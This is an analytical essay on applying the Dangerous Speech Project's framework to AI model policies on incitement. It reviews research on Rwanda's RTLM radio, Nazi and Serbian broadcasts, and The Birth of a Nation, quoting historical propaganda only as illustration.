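# Using dangerous speech frameworks to write AI model policies on incitement

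## What dangerous speech is and which decisions a model policy has to make

Dangerous speech is any expression that can increase the risk of its audience attacking people from another group or approving of such violence. Susan Benesch, an American legal scholar and former journalist, proposed the concept in the early 2010s. The organization she founded, the Dangerous Speech Project, has since developed it into a method for judging how far a message prepares one group for violence against another. Its first users monitored countries at risk of mass violence. AI companies now face a related problem, because their models write speeches, posts and songs on request, and the companies have to decide which requests a model should decline.

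The Dangerous Speech Project explains its definition in *Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide* (about the end of 2018). The definition refers to risk because nobody can normally prove that speech caused an attack. People commit violence for many reasons and often do not fully understand their own. Calling a message dangerous is therefore an educated guess about its likely effect on others. Violence here means bodily harm, so discrimination, social exclusion and doxing (publishing someone's private details to harass them) do not count, however serious. The definition covers condoning violence as well as committing it because even in the largest massacres a small number of people, usually young men, do the killing, and many more approve of it.

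Scholars use "in-group" for the group that a message addresses and "out-group" for the group that it describes as different or hostile. The difference between the groups has to matter to the audience. Religion, ethnicity and class are common examples, and an occupation such as journalism can also qualify, but attendance at the same school does not. Attacks on a single person usually aren't dangerous speech unless that person represents a group. For example, the Pakistanis who called for Malala Yousafzai's death saw her as a leader of traitorous women.

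### From a test for courts to a tool for early warning

In the early 2000s, Benesch noticed that political leaders in very different countries had talked in much the same way in the months and years before mass violence. "It's as if there's some horrible school that they all attend," she said in The Markup's *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023).

She first applied the observation to law. In 1998 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, the court that the United Nations set up after the 1994 genocide, issued the world's first conviction for incitement to genocide. More cases followed. In *The New Law of Incitement to Genocide*, Benesch (2009) complained that the courts had never explained how to tell this crime from speech that is merely hateful. One of her examples was Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan politician who addressed about 500 followers seventeen months before the genocide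 began and later fled to Canada. A Canadian appeal judge found that the themes of his speeches were "elections, courage and love". The Supreme Court of Canada then read the same material as incitement to genocide. None of the Canadian judges could read the speech in Kinyarwanda, the language he gave it in, and the translators disagreed about its meaning.

Benesch proposed that courts ask whether a speech, when delivered, had a reasonable possibility of leading to genocide. She listed six factors: whether the audience understood the speech as a call to genocide, whether the speaker had influence over that audience, whether the audience had the means to kill, whether violence had already occurred, whether other sources of news had disappeared, and whether the speech had certain linguistic hallmarks. At that stage she named only two hallmarks: descriptions of the victims as subhuman and false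 warnings that the victims were planning to annihilate the majority. To show why the speaker matters, she imagined herself in Times Square repeating, with no effect, the exact words for which Rwandans had stood trial.

The later framework keeps most of this but changes the purpose. It covers violence between groups in general and produces a forecast for people who want to prevent it. In *Dangerous Speech and Dangerous Ideology*, Leader Maynard and Benesch (2016) combined it with research on the ideologies behind mass atrocities and recommended the combined model for monitoring and prevention. A model policy has to deal with single requests from strangers, without the knowledge of local conflicts that someone monitoring one country for months would have. Benesch told The Markup in January 2023 that Facebook, Twitter, Google and Spotify had drawn on the framework's ideas in deciding which content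 to permit, but as far as she knew, no company had adopted the whole framework, even for moderating social media.

### Five elements and five hallmarks

An analyst who uses the five-part framework examines a message together with its audience, context, speaker and medium. The analyst asks whether the audience is already frightened, grieving or used to obeying, and whether it trusts the speaker. For context, the analyst checks whether the audience's group and the group the message targets have fought before, whether they compete for land or water, and whether the law already treats one of them as inferior. The medium matters too, including whether it reaches many people, repeats the message often or supplies the only news the audience gets. The analyst then judges whether the message would make people readier to commit or condone violence. The Dangerous Speech Project insists that someone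 with deep knowledge of the language and culture take part. In Kenya, more than one person told Benesch that they heard a message in English or Kiswahili with their heads, and the same message in their mother tongue with their hearts.

The worked examples that follow use two invented groups in place of real ones, the Arvans and the Belians, who share a valley. A rumour spreads among the Arvans, who are the majority, that Belians are hiding weapons in a prayer house. When an Arvan student abroad reads the rumour aloud in a seminar on propaganda, there is almost no danger. The danger is high when the valley's most popular Arvan preacher repeats the same words every night on the only radio station, a week after a killing, to listeners who lost relatives in the last round of fighting. Knowing whether the weapons exist would not settle how dangerous the rumour is, because the Project holds that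 dangerous speech can be equally effective whether it is accurate, false or exaggerated. A policy that prohibits only false claims of a threat would therefore miss some dangerous speech, but prohibiting every report of a threat would stop the valley's newspaper from doing its job.

For the message itself, the Project looks for hallmarks, which are rhetorical patterns that recur in dangerous speech but do not by themselves make a message dangerous. It lists five and expects the list to grow:

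- Dehumanization describes or treats people as something other or less than human. Hutu extremist media in Rwanda called Tutsi "cockroaches".
- Accusation in a mirror attributes to the out-group the violence that one's own side intends, or that the speaker is urging on it. The Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić, whose forces killed more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, had earlier accused Muslims and others of planning the "complete annihilation" of the Serbs.
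- A threat to group integrity or purity presents the out-group as a source of rot or corruption. A 1931 cartoon in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* drew a Jew as the worm in an apple.
- Asserted attacks on women and girls present the men of the out-group as a danger to those whom the in-group's men feel bound to protect. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921, white mobs destroyed Black residents' homes after a report of such an assault.
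- Questioning in-group loyalty casts sympathizers within one's own group as traitors. In December 1990 the Rwandan newspaper *Kangura* did this to Hutus who had romantic or business ties with Tutsi.

The Project rules out any list of dangerous words, because the same words can be inflammatory in one setting and harmless in another. It also says that no hallmark is necessary or sufficient to make speech dangerous. Of the five elements, only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always required, so an anonymous leaflet can be dangerous even though nobody knows the speaker. Danger is also a matter of degree, and once people accept a moderately dangerous message, a worse one seems less shocking. Dangerous speech is usually plainest just before an outbreak of violence and tends to be coded and ambiguous in the months and years before that.

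The dangerous speech framework leaves two decisions to the policy writer. It places messages on a scale but sets no cut-off for when a company should refuse, so the writer has to choose one. The writer also has to decide what the model should assume about the audience, which is one of the framework's two indispensable elements but which a model can seldom observe.

### Why the collected examples all have hallmarks

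The Dangerous Speech Project also reports that every example of dangerous speech it has found contains at least one hallmark. To judge whether hallmarks are a good detector, we need to know how often they appear in both dangerous and harmless messages. The Project's examples can only show how often they appear in dangerous ones, because it collected the examples for being dangerous.

How well a search for hallmarks finds dangerous speech depends on how often harmless messages have hallmarks too, which can't be learned from dangerous examples alone. Suppose that 100 of a million messages about Belians are dangerous, and that all 100 have a hallmark. If one in a hundred harmless messages also has one, the search returns about 10,100 messages, of which only about one in a hundred is dangerous. If one in ten thousand harmless messages has one, the search returns about 200 messages, and about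 half are dangerous.

Identifying dangerous speech by its hallmarks is also somewhat circular. Researchers found the hallmarks by reading dangerous speech, and anyone who has learned the list will be quicker to recognize a new message as dangerous when it fits. The collection also overrepresents places where violence broke out. *Countering Dangerous Speech, Protecting Free Speech*, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's report on a 2014 seminar, notes that hateful and inflammatory speech is common, while the mass violence associated with it is rare.

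In an essay for the Mississippi Free Press, the social psychologist H. Colleen Sinclair compares the features of dangerous speech to smoking, because they raise the risk of harm without guaranteeing it. That is probably the right way to think about hallmarks, but doctors know what smoking does because they compared smokers with non-smokers, and the Project's collection has no comparison group of speech without the hallmarks. Sinclair does describe one study with a comparison, in which researchers measured the emotions in speeches by leaders including Hitler and Gandhi and tested whether these predicted later violence or nonviolence. Anger, contempt and disgust predicted violence, particularly in combination. However, the study tested emotions, and the Project's guide includes no equivalent test of the five hallmarks.

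### Hate speech, incitement and help with an attack

Hate speech generally means vilifying people because they belong to a group, though definitions vary. South Africa's law extends to pregnancy, marital status and conscience, while most countries have no offence of hate speech as such. The most familiar harm of hate speech is that it directly humiliates or frightens the people it describes, whereas dangerous speech harms people indirectly by moving others to act against them. Dangerous speech also often spreads fear rather than hatred. The rumour about the prayer house contains no insult to Belians, and many of the Arvans who pass it on will be sincerely afraid.

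The Dangerous Speech Project now says on its website that dangerous speech and hate speech overlap only partly, though Benesch once described dangerous speech as a subset of hate speech in an interview with Rukmini S. for *The Hindu*. The change matters for a policy because even a good rule against hate speech will miss dangerous speech that isn't hate speech, such as the rumour. It will also catch the Arvan who shouts a slur at a Belian in the street, which injures her but may not move any bystander to violence.

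Benesch has argued that dangerous speech is also a less subjective category than hate speech, because it depends on a consequence that nearly everyone wants to avoid. People do agree about mass violence more readily than about what counts as hatred. But deciding whether a particular message could help to bring about mass violence requires a forecast, and careful readers can disagree about that as sharply as the Canadian judges did over Mugesera.

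Incitement means encouraging others to commit violence or another unlawful act, as defined by a given law. Legal definitions differ enough to need separate treatment. Dangerous speech is broader, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes it as including speech that "assembles the tinder to which incitement provides the spark". No country's penal code makes dangerous speech a crime, and the Project does not want one to. Sinclair notes that scholars rarely find direct commands in the speeches and propaganda that precede violence. A policy that covers only direct commands will therefore miss most dangerous speech, while a broader one will also affect a great deal of lawful political speech.

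Help with planning an attack is also different from dangerous speech. An Arvan who asks a model how to get past the guards at a Belian prayer house has already decided to act, or is close to it, and the answer would give him a means. The model can refuse without considering whether an audience is susceptible. Companies do not always keep the two categories separate. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* puts weapons under their own heading, but its heading on inciting violence covers people who "facilitate" an act of violence as well as people who promote one. That may be sensible in a contract with users, but it invites confusion in instructions for a model, because a model can usually judge a request for planning help by its content and often can't judge a request for dangerous speech that way.

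A policy author also has to take a position on the Project's preferred remedy. The Project opposes limiting dangerous speech through censorship, arguing that people who cannot voice a grievance peacefully become more likely to turn to violence and that censors working at scale make many mistakes. It favours teaching audiences to resist such speech, and counterspeech, meaning direct replies to it. Benesch does accept some automated detection. In the interview with The Markup, she suggested that platforms build classifiers for dangerous speech, have humans review the findings, and leave up content that is provocative but not dangerous. Whether a model's refusal to write something amounts to censorship is disputed, but a company that bases refusals on this framework is using it to support a remedy that the Project did not recommend.

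### Four places where a company can act

The first place is the usage policy, a company's rules on what people may do with its model. Anthropic, for example, forbids anyone to use its products to incite or promote violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. Because such a rule applies to people, it can depend on their purpose. It can forbid an Arvan politician to produce leaflets against Belians with the model but allow an Arvan historian to analyse the same leaflets.

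A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is a company's written account of how its model should respond. OpenAI presents the *Model Spec* as a complement to its usage policies. Purpose is much harder to use in a behaviour specification. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's intent or what will happen with the answer. Other parts of the system therefore have to handle some misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gave the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. The model should answer, and if a thief gets the same list by posing as a shopkeeper, OpenAI treats that as human misuse, which its usage policies cover. A teacher's request for an account of how Arvan broadcasters turned their listeners against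 Belians is the same kind of case.

The third place is the classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category such as allowed or disallowed. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of its model Claude, prompted or trained to detect particular violations during a conversation. When a classifier flags a violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether.

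Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier treats as disallowed, such as a Belian's complaint that quotes the slurs she has heard. A false negative is a disallowed text that passes, such as a coded appeal that only Arvans understand. With a given classifier, a company can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so it has to state in its policy which kind it prefers for which texts.

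Finally, a company can act against accounts, with warnings, limits, suspension or termination. It can then look at patterns across many conversations, and forty slightly different leaflets about Belians in one evening are better evidence of a campaign than any one of them. Mistakes are also more serious, because a wrong ban can take away a user's access to the whole service, where a wrong refusal withholds one answer. Suspicion strong enough to justify a more careful reply may therefore be far too weak to justify closing an account. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of every kind, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and just under 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is the false positive rate, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, and some people who were wrongly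 banned will never have appealed.

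## Weighing the evidence on hate radio in Rwanda

People who want to restrict incitement often cite the Rwandan radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which urged its listeners to kill Tutsi during the 1994 genocide. Researchers disagree about how much of the killing RTLM caused, and through what mechanism. The mechanism matters for an AI model policy because a rule against certain kinds of content can only prevent violence that such content would have helped cause.

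### The station and its broadcasts

Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of about 10% of the population. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army led by Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. Hutu hard-liners founded the radio station RTLM in April 1993 to counter the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda (Richards, Baele and Coan, *Studying "Radio Machete"*, 2019). It went on air on 8 July (Kirschke, *Broadcasting Genocide*, 1996). Ferdinand Nahimana, who had earlier run the state agency that regulated the media, helped to set up the station, wrote editorials and gave journalists scripts to read. President Juvénal Habyarimana was one of its strongest backers. With its pop music, phone-ins and gossip, RTLM soon became the most popular station in a country where most people got their news only from the radio.

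RTLM's broadcasts changed after 6 April 1994, when attackers shot down the president's plane and Hutu extremists took over the government. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, summarizes both periods from the record of the tribunal that later convicted the station's founders. Before then, broadcasters described Rwandan history as Tutsi oppression of the Hutu, blurred the difference between Tutsi rebels and civilians, and often used the word for "cockroach". They were also already accusing some Tutsi civilians by name of helping the rebels. Afterwards, they called all Tutsi the enemy and demanded their extermination. They sometimes told killers where to find particular people, and they read out the licence plates of people trying to escape.

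Killers certainly listened to RTLM. On 10 April, the prosecutor in the capital, Kigali, crossed at least four roadblocks and found the men at every one listening to the station, according to the tribunal's findings in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). JusticeInfo reported the testimony of a survivor whose brother, sister-in-law and their seven children died after the station broadcast the family's names. By the time the rebels won the war in July, the killers had murdered at least 500,000 Tutsi.

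### Using the hills to measure the effect

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses Rwanda's terrain to estimate RTLM's effect on violence. Of two neighbouring villages at the same distance from a transmitter, one may have a clear line to it while a hill blocks the signal to the other, and that difference in reception has nothing to do with local politics. Simply comparing places that could receive RTLM with places that couldn't would mislead if the founders put their transmitters where they expected the most sympathetic Hutu audience, because those places might have differed in violence anyway.

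RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott entered their positions and power, along with a digital map of the terrain, into software that radio engineers use to predict reception. He used its predictions for each 90-by-90-metre square to calculate the share of each village that had a usable signal. He then compared villages only with others in the same commune (the administrative unit above the village), and adjusted for distance to the transmitter and for the village's own altitude and ruggedness. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on which hills happened to block the signal. He tested whether these differences were related to any other village characteristic in his data and found that they were not.

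To measure participation he used records from the gacaca courts, the local courts in which Rwanda tried people accused of taking part. They had prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized crimes, which he treats as militia violence, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals. He could match the data for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. His main equation was

log(prosecutions) = β × (share of village with reception) + controls + commune effect

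The estimate of β for all violence was between 0.48 and 0.53. Going from no reception to complete reception therefore increased prosecutions by 62 to 69% (a factor of e^β). But few villages had close to complete reception. Danning, who reanalysed the same data, counted only 104 where at least half the village had reception. A more typical difference in reception, of one standard deviation or about 23 percentage points, was associated with 12 to 13% more prosecutions.

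Yanagizawa-Drott then asked whether reception in one village affected violence in others. Militia prosecutions were about 48% higher when the share of people with reception in villages within ten kilometres was one standard deviation (18 percentage points) higher. He found no such effect from villages further away, and none on individual violence at any distance.

Finally, Yanagizawa-Drott used these estimates to calculate how many prosecutions there would have been without RTLM. By this calculation, the station was responsible for 9.9% of all participation, or about 51,000 people. The share was 6.5% for individual violence and 29% for militia violence. That 29% represents roughly 22,000 militia members, about 16,000 of whom joined because of reception in neighbouring villages. These model estimates assume that the leaders of the genocide would not have found another way to reach people without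 RTLM. He also estimates that the station caused about 50,000 deaths, but calls this figure speculative because it assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions.

Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation. Where more Tutsi died, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, which would make RTLM's effect look too small. If good radio reception made people more likely to bring cases after the war, the effect would look too large. Yanagizawa-Drott addressed the second possibility by running the same analysis on reception of Radio Rwanda, the country's only station while the courts were being set up. Better reception of that station had no significant effect on prosecutions. He also found, using a household survey from 1999 and 2000, that mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, chiefly sons. The killers targeted males disproportionately, so this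 is consistent with RTLM having increased the violence itself.

The comparison with Radio Rwanda makes it unlikely that radio itself was responsible. But it does not isolate the effect of the hallmarks of dangerous speech, because the two stations differed in many other ways. Listeners trusted RTLM and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda, which played classical music on the morning after the president's death while RTLM reported the news. RTLM also broadcast speeches by ministers and information about where to find victims. The 9.9% estimate covers the combined effect of all this, and nobody has worked out how much came from dehumanizing language or claims of threat.

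### What perpetrators said about the radio

The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical view several years earlier, in *What Is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He challenged the popular idea of "radio machete", in which broadcasts filled ordinary people with hatred or gave orders that they obeyed. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of the article, sets out tests of reach, timing and content, along with a survey of perpetrators.

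He argued that RTLM's broadcasts did not reach the whole country, although the genocide was national. He compared four guesses about the station's range with the dates on which killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes, and none fitted well. But his information on the transmitters was poor. It came partly from a technician at the tribunal, who described the Mount Muhe transmitter as weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of 1,000 watts came from the Rwandan government's broadcasting agency, and if it is right, the technician's account considerably understates RTLM's range.

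Straus found that the most inflammatory broadcasts came after mid-May, when most of the victims were already dead. This would be strong evidence if we had most of the broadcasts, but Straus had 34 transcripts, of which only four came from the first month of the genocide and eleven had no date. Richards and colleagues argue that he did not sufficiently justify his selection, and note that even a larger collection used by another researcher covered only 55 of RTLM's 361 days on air. Straus acknowledges that the apparent escalation may partly reflect which tapes survived.

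The survey is harder to dismiss. In 2002 Straus questioned 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. None of them named radio as the main reason for taking part. About 85% said no when asked directly whether radio had led them to join the attacks. Most said that someone had recruited them face to face, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. The 15% who said yes tended to have committed more violence and were more likely to have been leaders. Straus cautions that the most violent men may have sought out RTLM because they already agreed with it.

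Convicted killers may lie about their motives or not know them, but even if every one of them answered truthfully, the survey would not contradict Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. Suppose a militia leader hears RTLM, decides to act and walks to the next village to recruit ten men. All ten can honestly say that the radio did not lead them to kill, although they might have stayed at home without it. Yanagizawa-Drott uses Straus's interviews to explain the effect on neighbouring villages. The two papers also agree on more than their titles suggest, because if RTLM accounted for a tenth of participation, nine-tenths would have happened without it. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a 2011 comment on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, had already pointed out that an estimate of radio's average effect could not disprove Straus's main argument, that the broadcasts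 mattered only within a wider context of violence. Straus repeated his conclusion when he republished his article in 2019, calling radio's effects "marginal and conditional".

### Doubts about reception, and a newer analysis

Danning objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM, not whether they listened. In Zambia and Kenya, researchers had found that people carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets. Rwandans seem to have done much the same. Danning cites a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told his neighbours what he had heard. A village where the signal covered a tenth of the area might therefore have had nearly as many listeners as one where it covered half.

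Danning wrote the article while working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free speech organization, but his objection is reasonable. It is less clear that it weakens the finding, because random errors in measuring who listened would normally hide an effect or make it look smaller. Errors would produce a false effect only if they were systematically related to violence. Danning suggests that a government programme that had moved many households to hillsides or valley bottoms could have caused such errors, but he doesn't show that it did. He also notes that 34% of households owned a radio while only about 20% of people could receive RTLM, and suspects that more people were listening than the reception data imply. This argument is weak because the ownership figure comes from a 1991 census, two years before RTLM existed, when people bought radios to hear other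 stations.

Danning also tested whether knowing a village's RTLM reception helps predict its violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict prosecutions in the remaining quarter, and repeated this over a hundred random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without it. In a post for his employer, FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, Danning argues that a factor which adds nothing to prediction is unlikely to be a cause. But a real cause can add little to prediction. A typical difference in reception changed prosecutions by about an eighth, and many other factors had larger effects, so a true effect of that size would rarely change which of two villages had more prosecutions. His test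 does show that RTLM reception was a poor guide to where the worst violence happened.

Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) pose a more serious challenge in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*. They used new data on RTLM's coverage and what they describe as more accurate measures of participation than earlier researchers had. They found no significant association between coverage and the level of participation, but violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage. They argue that the broadcasts helped assemble a critical mass of people who started the killing locally, after which it grew for other reasons.

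This later result conflicts with Yanagizawa-Drott's on participation and Straus's on timing. A finding of "no significant association" doesn't rule out a modest effect, but it does make it unsafe to quote 10% as an established figure. Current evidence best supports the view that RTLM helped to start the killing in some places and drew in some militia members, while its effect on the total number of participants remains uncertain. Nobody in this debate has produced good evidence for the popular view that the radio turned a peaceful population into killers.

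### Persuasion, coordination and signalling

Broadcasts like RTLM's can increase violence in at least three ways. They can persuade listeners by changing what they believe or feel about the other group. They can coordinate people already willing to kill by telling them where to go or assuring them that others will join in. And they can signal that the authorities approve of the violence, so that people expect to be punished for refusing to take part but not for killing.

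Yanagizawa-Drott's account of the mechanism changed as he revised the paper. In an early draft, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa, 2009), he treated RTLM as a public signal about what Hutu stood to gain or lose by taking part. In a later draft (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012), he modelled broadcasts as a means of coordination, in addition to any direct effect of their content. In the published version, he concludes that his data cannot separate the mechanisms, though some of his results fit one better than another.

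The evidence for coordination is the most concrete. Attacks followed broadcasts that named people and places, mainly around Kigali. The tribunal listed about ten such cases, and Straus points out that even twenty times as many would be a small part of the genocide. Coordination may also explain why radio reception in one village affected militia violence in the next but not killings by individuals, since militias travelled and worked together. There are hints that militia violence rose sharply only where most of a village could hear the station, as one would expect if men joined when they knew that others had heard the same message, but the margins of error are wide.

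The interviews support signalling well. Some of Straus's respondents said they learned from the broadcasts what the authorities wanted, and many said they took part because the authorities had told them to. After the extremists took power, RTLM made clear that killers would go unpunished and could take their victims' property. The threat to those who refused was credible, because militias and soldiers were killing Hutu who opposed the genocide. The authorities could also send such signals without radio. In the commune of Maraba, which had poor reception, the killing began almost two weeks after the president's death and one day after his successor visited.

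Persuasion is the hardest to establish. In Straus's survey, RTLM listeners held more negative views of Tutsi, but they may have held them before they tuned in. Yanagizawa-Drott found a weaker effect where more Hutu had been to primary school, perhaps because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. That would fit persuasion, but educated listeners might also have had better information about what the authorities would do. After the genocide, Paluck ran an experiment, reported in *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media* (2009), in which Rwandans listened for a year to a radio soap opera about reducing prejudice, while a control group heard one about health. The first group changed their behaviour and their perception of social norms, meaning what other people do and approve of. Radio can therefore influence how people treat each other, though a soap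 opera that encourages trust is very different from RTLM.

The evidence also has a gap for the months before April 1994. The Dangerous Speech Project's guide recounts that a witness at the founders' trial compared RTLM's work to spreading petrol through the country "little by little". Straus studied only the period of the genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott's measure of reception does not vary over the station's life, so he cannot tell whether listeners were responding to nine months of hostility or to a few weeks of instructions. The framework's hallmarks mostly describe the slow preparation of an audience, and nobody has separately measured the effect of that preparation in Rwanda.

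### What a rule about hallmarks could have changed

A policy based on hallmarks most directly addresses persuasion. If an Arvan activist asks a model for a series of posts that compare Belians to vermin and warn of a Belian massacre, the model can recognize these hallmarks and decline. But persuasion is also the mechanism with the weakest evidence in Rwanda, so the case gives such a policy some support, but less than people who cite RTLM usually assume.

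The same policy would do little about coordination. A list of Belian families with their addresses and licence plates contains no hallmark and could come from a parish office. It is dangerous because armed Arvans are looking for those families. A company needs other rules, on locating people and on help with planning an attack, and it should not expect a classifier trained on hateful language to catch these cases. In his post for FIRE, Danning similarly distinguishes broadcasts that guided killers to their victims from broadcasts that might have inspired hatred in people who felt none.

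Signalling depends mostly on who is speaking. If the Arvan governor announces that police will not patrol near the Belian prayer house this week, the notice sounds routine, but every Arvan in the valley understands that the police will not stop an attack. A model asked to help write the notice would probably not flag it, and refusing would make little difference because the governor could easily write it without help. Such signals sometimes contain hallmarks of dangerous speech. With its message of "kill or be killed", RTLM claimed that the Tutsi were about to attack and warned that Hutu who held back would count as accomplices. A rule covering threat claims and attacks on in-group loyalty would catch a message like that, but it would not reduce the governor's authority.

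In 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers, Roméo Dallaire, asked other governments to jam RTLM's signal. The US Defense Department estimated the cost at about $4 million. Opponents cited concerns about Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of the press, and State Department officials decided against jamming. It would have interrupted the hostile commentary, the names being broadcast and the official approval all at once. A model that declines to write a hateful script does much less, especially against a station that already has its own writers, transmitters and audience.

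## Weighing the evidence from other broadcasts, films and social media

Researchers have looked for effects like RTLM's in several other countries. Most found that hostile media increased hostility or violence, often among people who already disliked the group under attack. But nearly all of these studies compared people who had access to a station, a film or a website with people who did not, so they seldom show which features of the content mattered. A policy writer who wants to base rules on hallmarks needs that information.

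### Radio and what listeners already thought

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with better and worse radio reception before and after the Nazis took control of broadcasting. While the governments of the Weimar Republic controlled political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people had access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations began to support him, and the effect reversed during the campaign for the March election. This is good evidence that content mattered, since the same medium had opposite effects within a few years. But all political broadcasting changed at once, including who spoke and with what authority.

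Under the dictatorship, radio also increased antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews by ordinary citizens. The increase was largest in places with a long record of antisemitism, which the researchers traced as far back as medieval pogroms. Where that record was slight, the broadcasts reduced them. The measure of earlier attitudes is weak, because a medieval pogrom is a rough guide to what a town's residents thought in the 1930s. The state was also persecuting Jews everywhere by then, so the broadcasts may have taught people that the authorities would welcome denunciations, rather than changing anyone's opinion of Jews.

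A study from Croatia suggests that nationalist broadcasts can increase hostility among people they were not aimed at, which complicates the view that propaganda works best on people who are already hostile. About a decade after the war of 1991–95, Croats near the border could still pick up Serbian public radio, which was promoting Serbian nationalism to listeners in Serbia. In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) took an ordinary receiver to 139 Croatian villages and found reception in 16. After adjusting for geography, population and experience of the war, they estimated that reception raised the vote share of extreme Croatian nationalist parties in 2007 by 2.3 percentage points, when the average was about 7%. Graffiti insulting Serbs was about twice as common in the villages with reception. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no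 such effect.

The effect on votes was smaller in villages that had suffered more in the war. The researchers suggest that vivid memories had already made people there nationalistic, so the radio had little further effect. Earlier hostility may therefore make propaganda more effective, but only until the people it could persuade already agree with it.

The Croatian listeners were also members of the out-group. They overheard propaganda meant for Serbs and became more hostile to Serbs. This matters for a company's assessment of harm because a broadcast that Arvans make for Arvans can also frighten Belians into arming themselves. But the study did not measure violence, and 16 villages is a small sample. The reception data were also rough. When the researchers questioned 70 people in nine villages, 56% of those in villages classed as having no Serbian radio said they could receive it.

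The same team ran a laboratory experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of content. Eighty ethnic Croatian students listened to Croatian radio alone, to Croatian radio mixed with Serbian public radio, or to Croatian radio mixed with a private Serbian station that was more neutral about Croats. Both groups that heard Serbian radio expressed more animosity towards Serbs than the group that heard only Croatian radio, and the increase was larger with the public station. The researchers concluded that most of the effect came from hostile content, because both stations would have had the same effect if students were only reacting to a reminder that Serbs lived nearby. However, the experiment compared two stations that differed in their presenters, topics and tone as well as in their hostility. The final article (2014) keeps the findings on votes, graffiti and students.

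### Large effects estimated from few attacks

Lynchings and arson attacks are rare in any one place and week, so even a study that covers a whole country for years can depend on a few events. The best-known examples are studies of a silent film and of Facebook.

D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) tells a fictional story about the founding of the Ku Klux Klan. In one scene, a freed Black man, played by a white actor in blackface, chases a white woman until she leaps off a cliff. At the climax, Klansmen rescue another white woman from a mixed-race kidnapper. The film contains one of the five hallmarks, the assertion of an attack on women and girls, and it glorifies the men who take revenge.

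The three-hour film needed an orchestra and elaborate equipment, so companies toured with it for nearly five years, reaching different towns at different times. Ang, in *The Birth of a Nation* (2023), used newspaper advertisements and a trade magazine to date its first showing in 621 counties. He then compared the weekly probability of a lynching or race riot before and after the film arrived, adjusting for permanent differences between counties and for anything that affected a whole state in a given week.

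In the five weeks beginning with the film's arrival, the weekly probability of a lynching in a county rose by 0.11 percentage points. The sample average was 0.03%, and Ang describes the change as a roughly fourfold increase. This amounts to only three or four additional lynchings across 621 counties. The estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the similar estimate for race riots is much less certain (p = 0.30). Only 15 of the counties had a lynching or riot in the year after the film arrived.

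To test whether chance could explain this, Ang gave the counties random arrival dates and repeated the analysis 500 times. Only two of the 500 trials produced a larger estimate than the real dates did for lynchings in the weeks after arrival, though 7.4% did for riots. He also ran the analysis on *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy that sold more tickets, and found little sign of violence after its screenings. The lynching result is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but "fourfold" is not a precise measurement.

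His results on the Klan itself involve many more events. The original Klan had disappeared in the 1870s. A preacher refounded it six months after the premiere and timed his recruitment to the film's opening in Atlanta. Ang compared counties with and without a cinema in 1914, because those without one were less likely to get the film. He estimated that a screening raised the probability of a local Klan chapter by 1930 by more than 60 percentage points. Counties with cinemas may have been easier places for any organization to recruit, because they were larger and better connected. Ang replies that cinemas did not predict Klan chapters in Kansas, whose governor had banned the film, and that cinemas built after the tour ended did not predict them either.

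Robert Kaestner rejects Ang's whole analysis. In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023), he calls it "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. Econ Journal Watch published the critique in *Volume 20, Issue 2, September 2023* without a reply from Ang, because Kaestner finished it too late for the editors to ask for one. In *Reconciliation Narratives* (2023), Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues studied how the film's version of the Civil War affected attitudes to national reunification and racial discrimination. Ang reports that his results hold when he uses their screening data. This makes his screening dates more credible but doesn't answer objections to his method.

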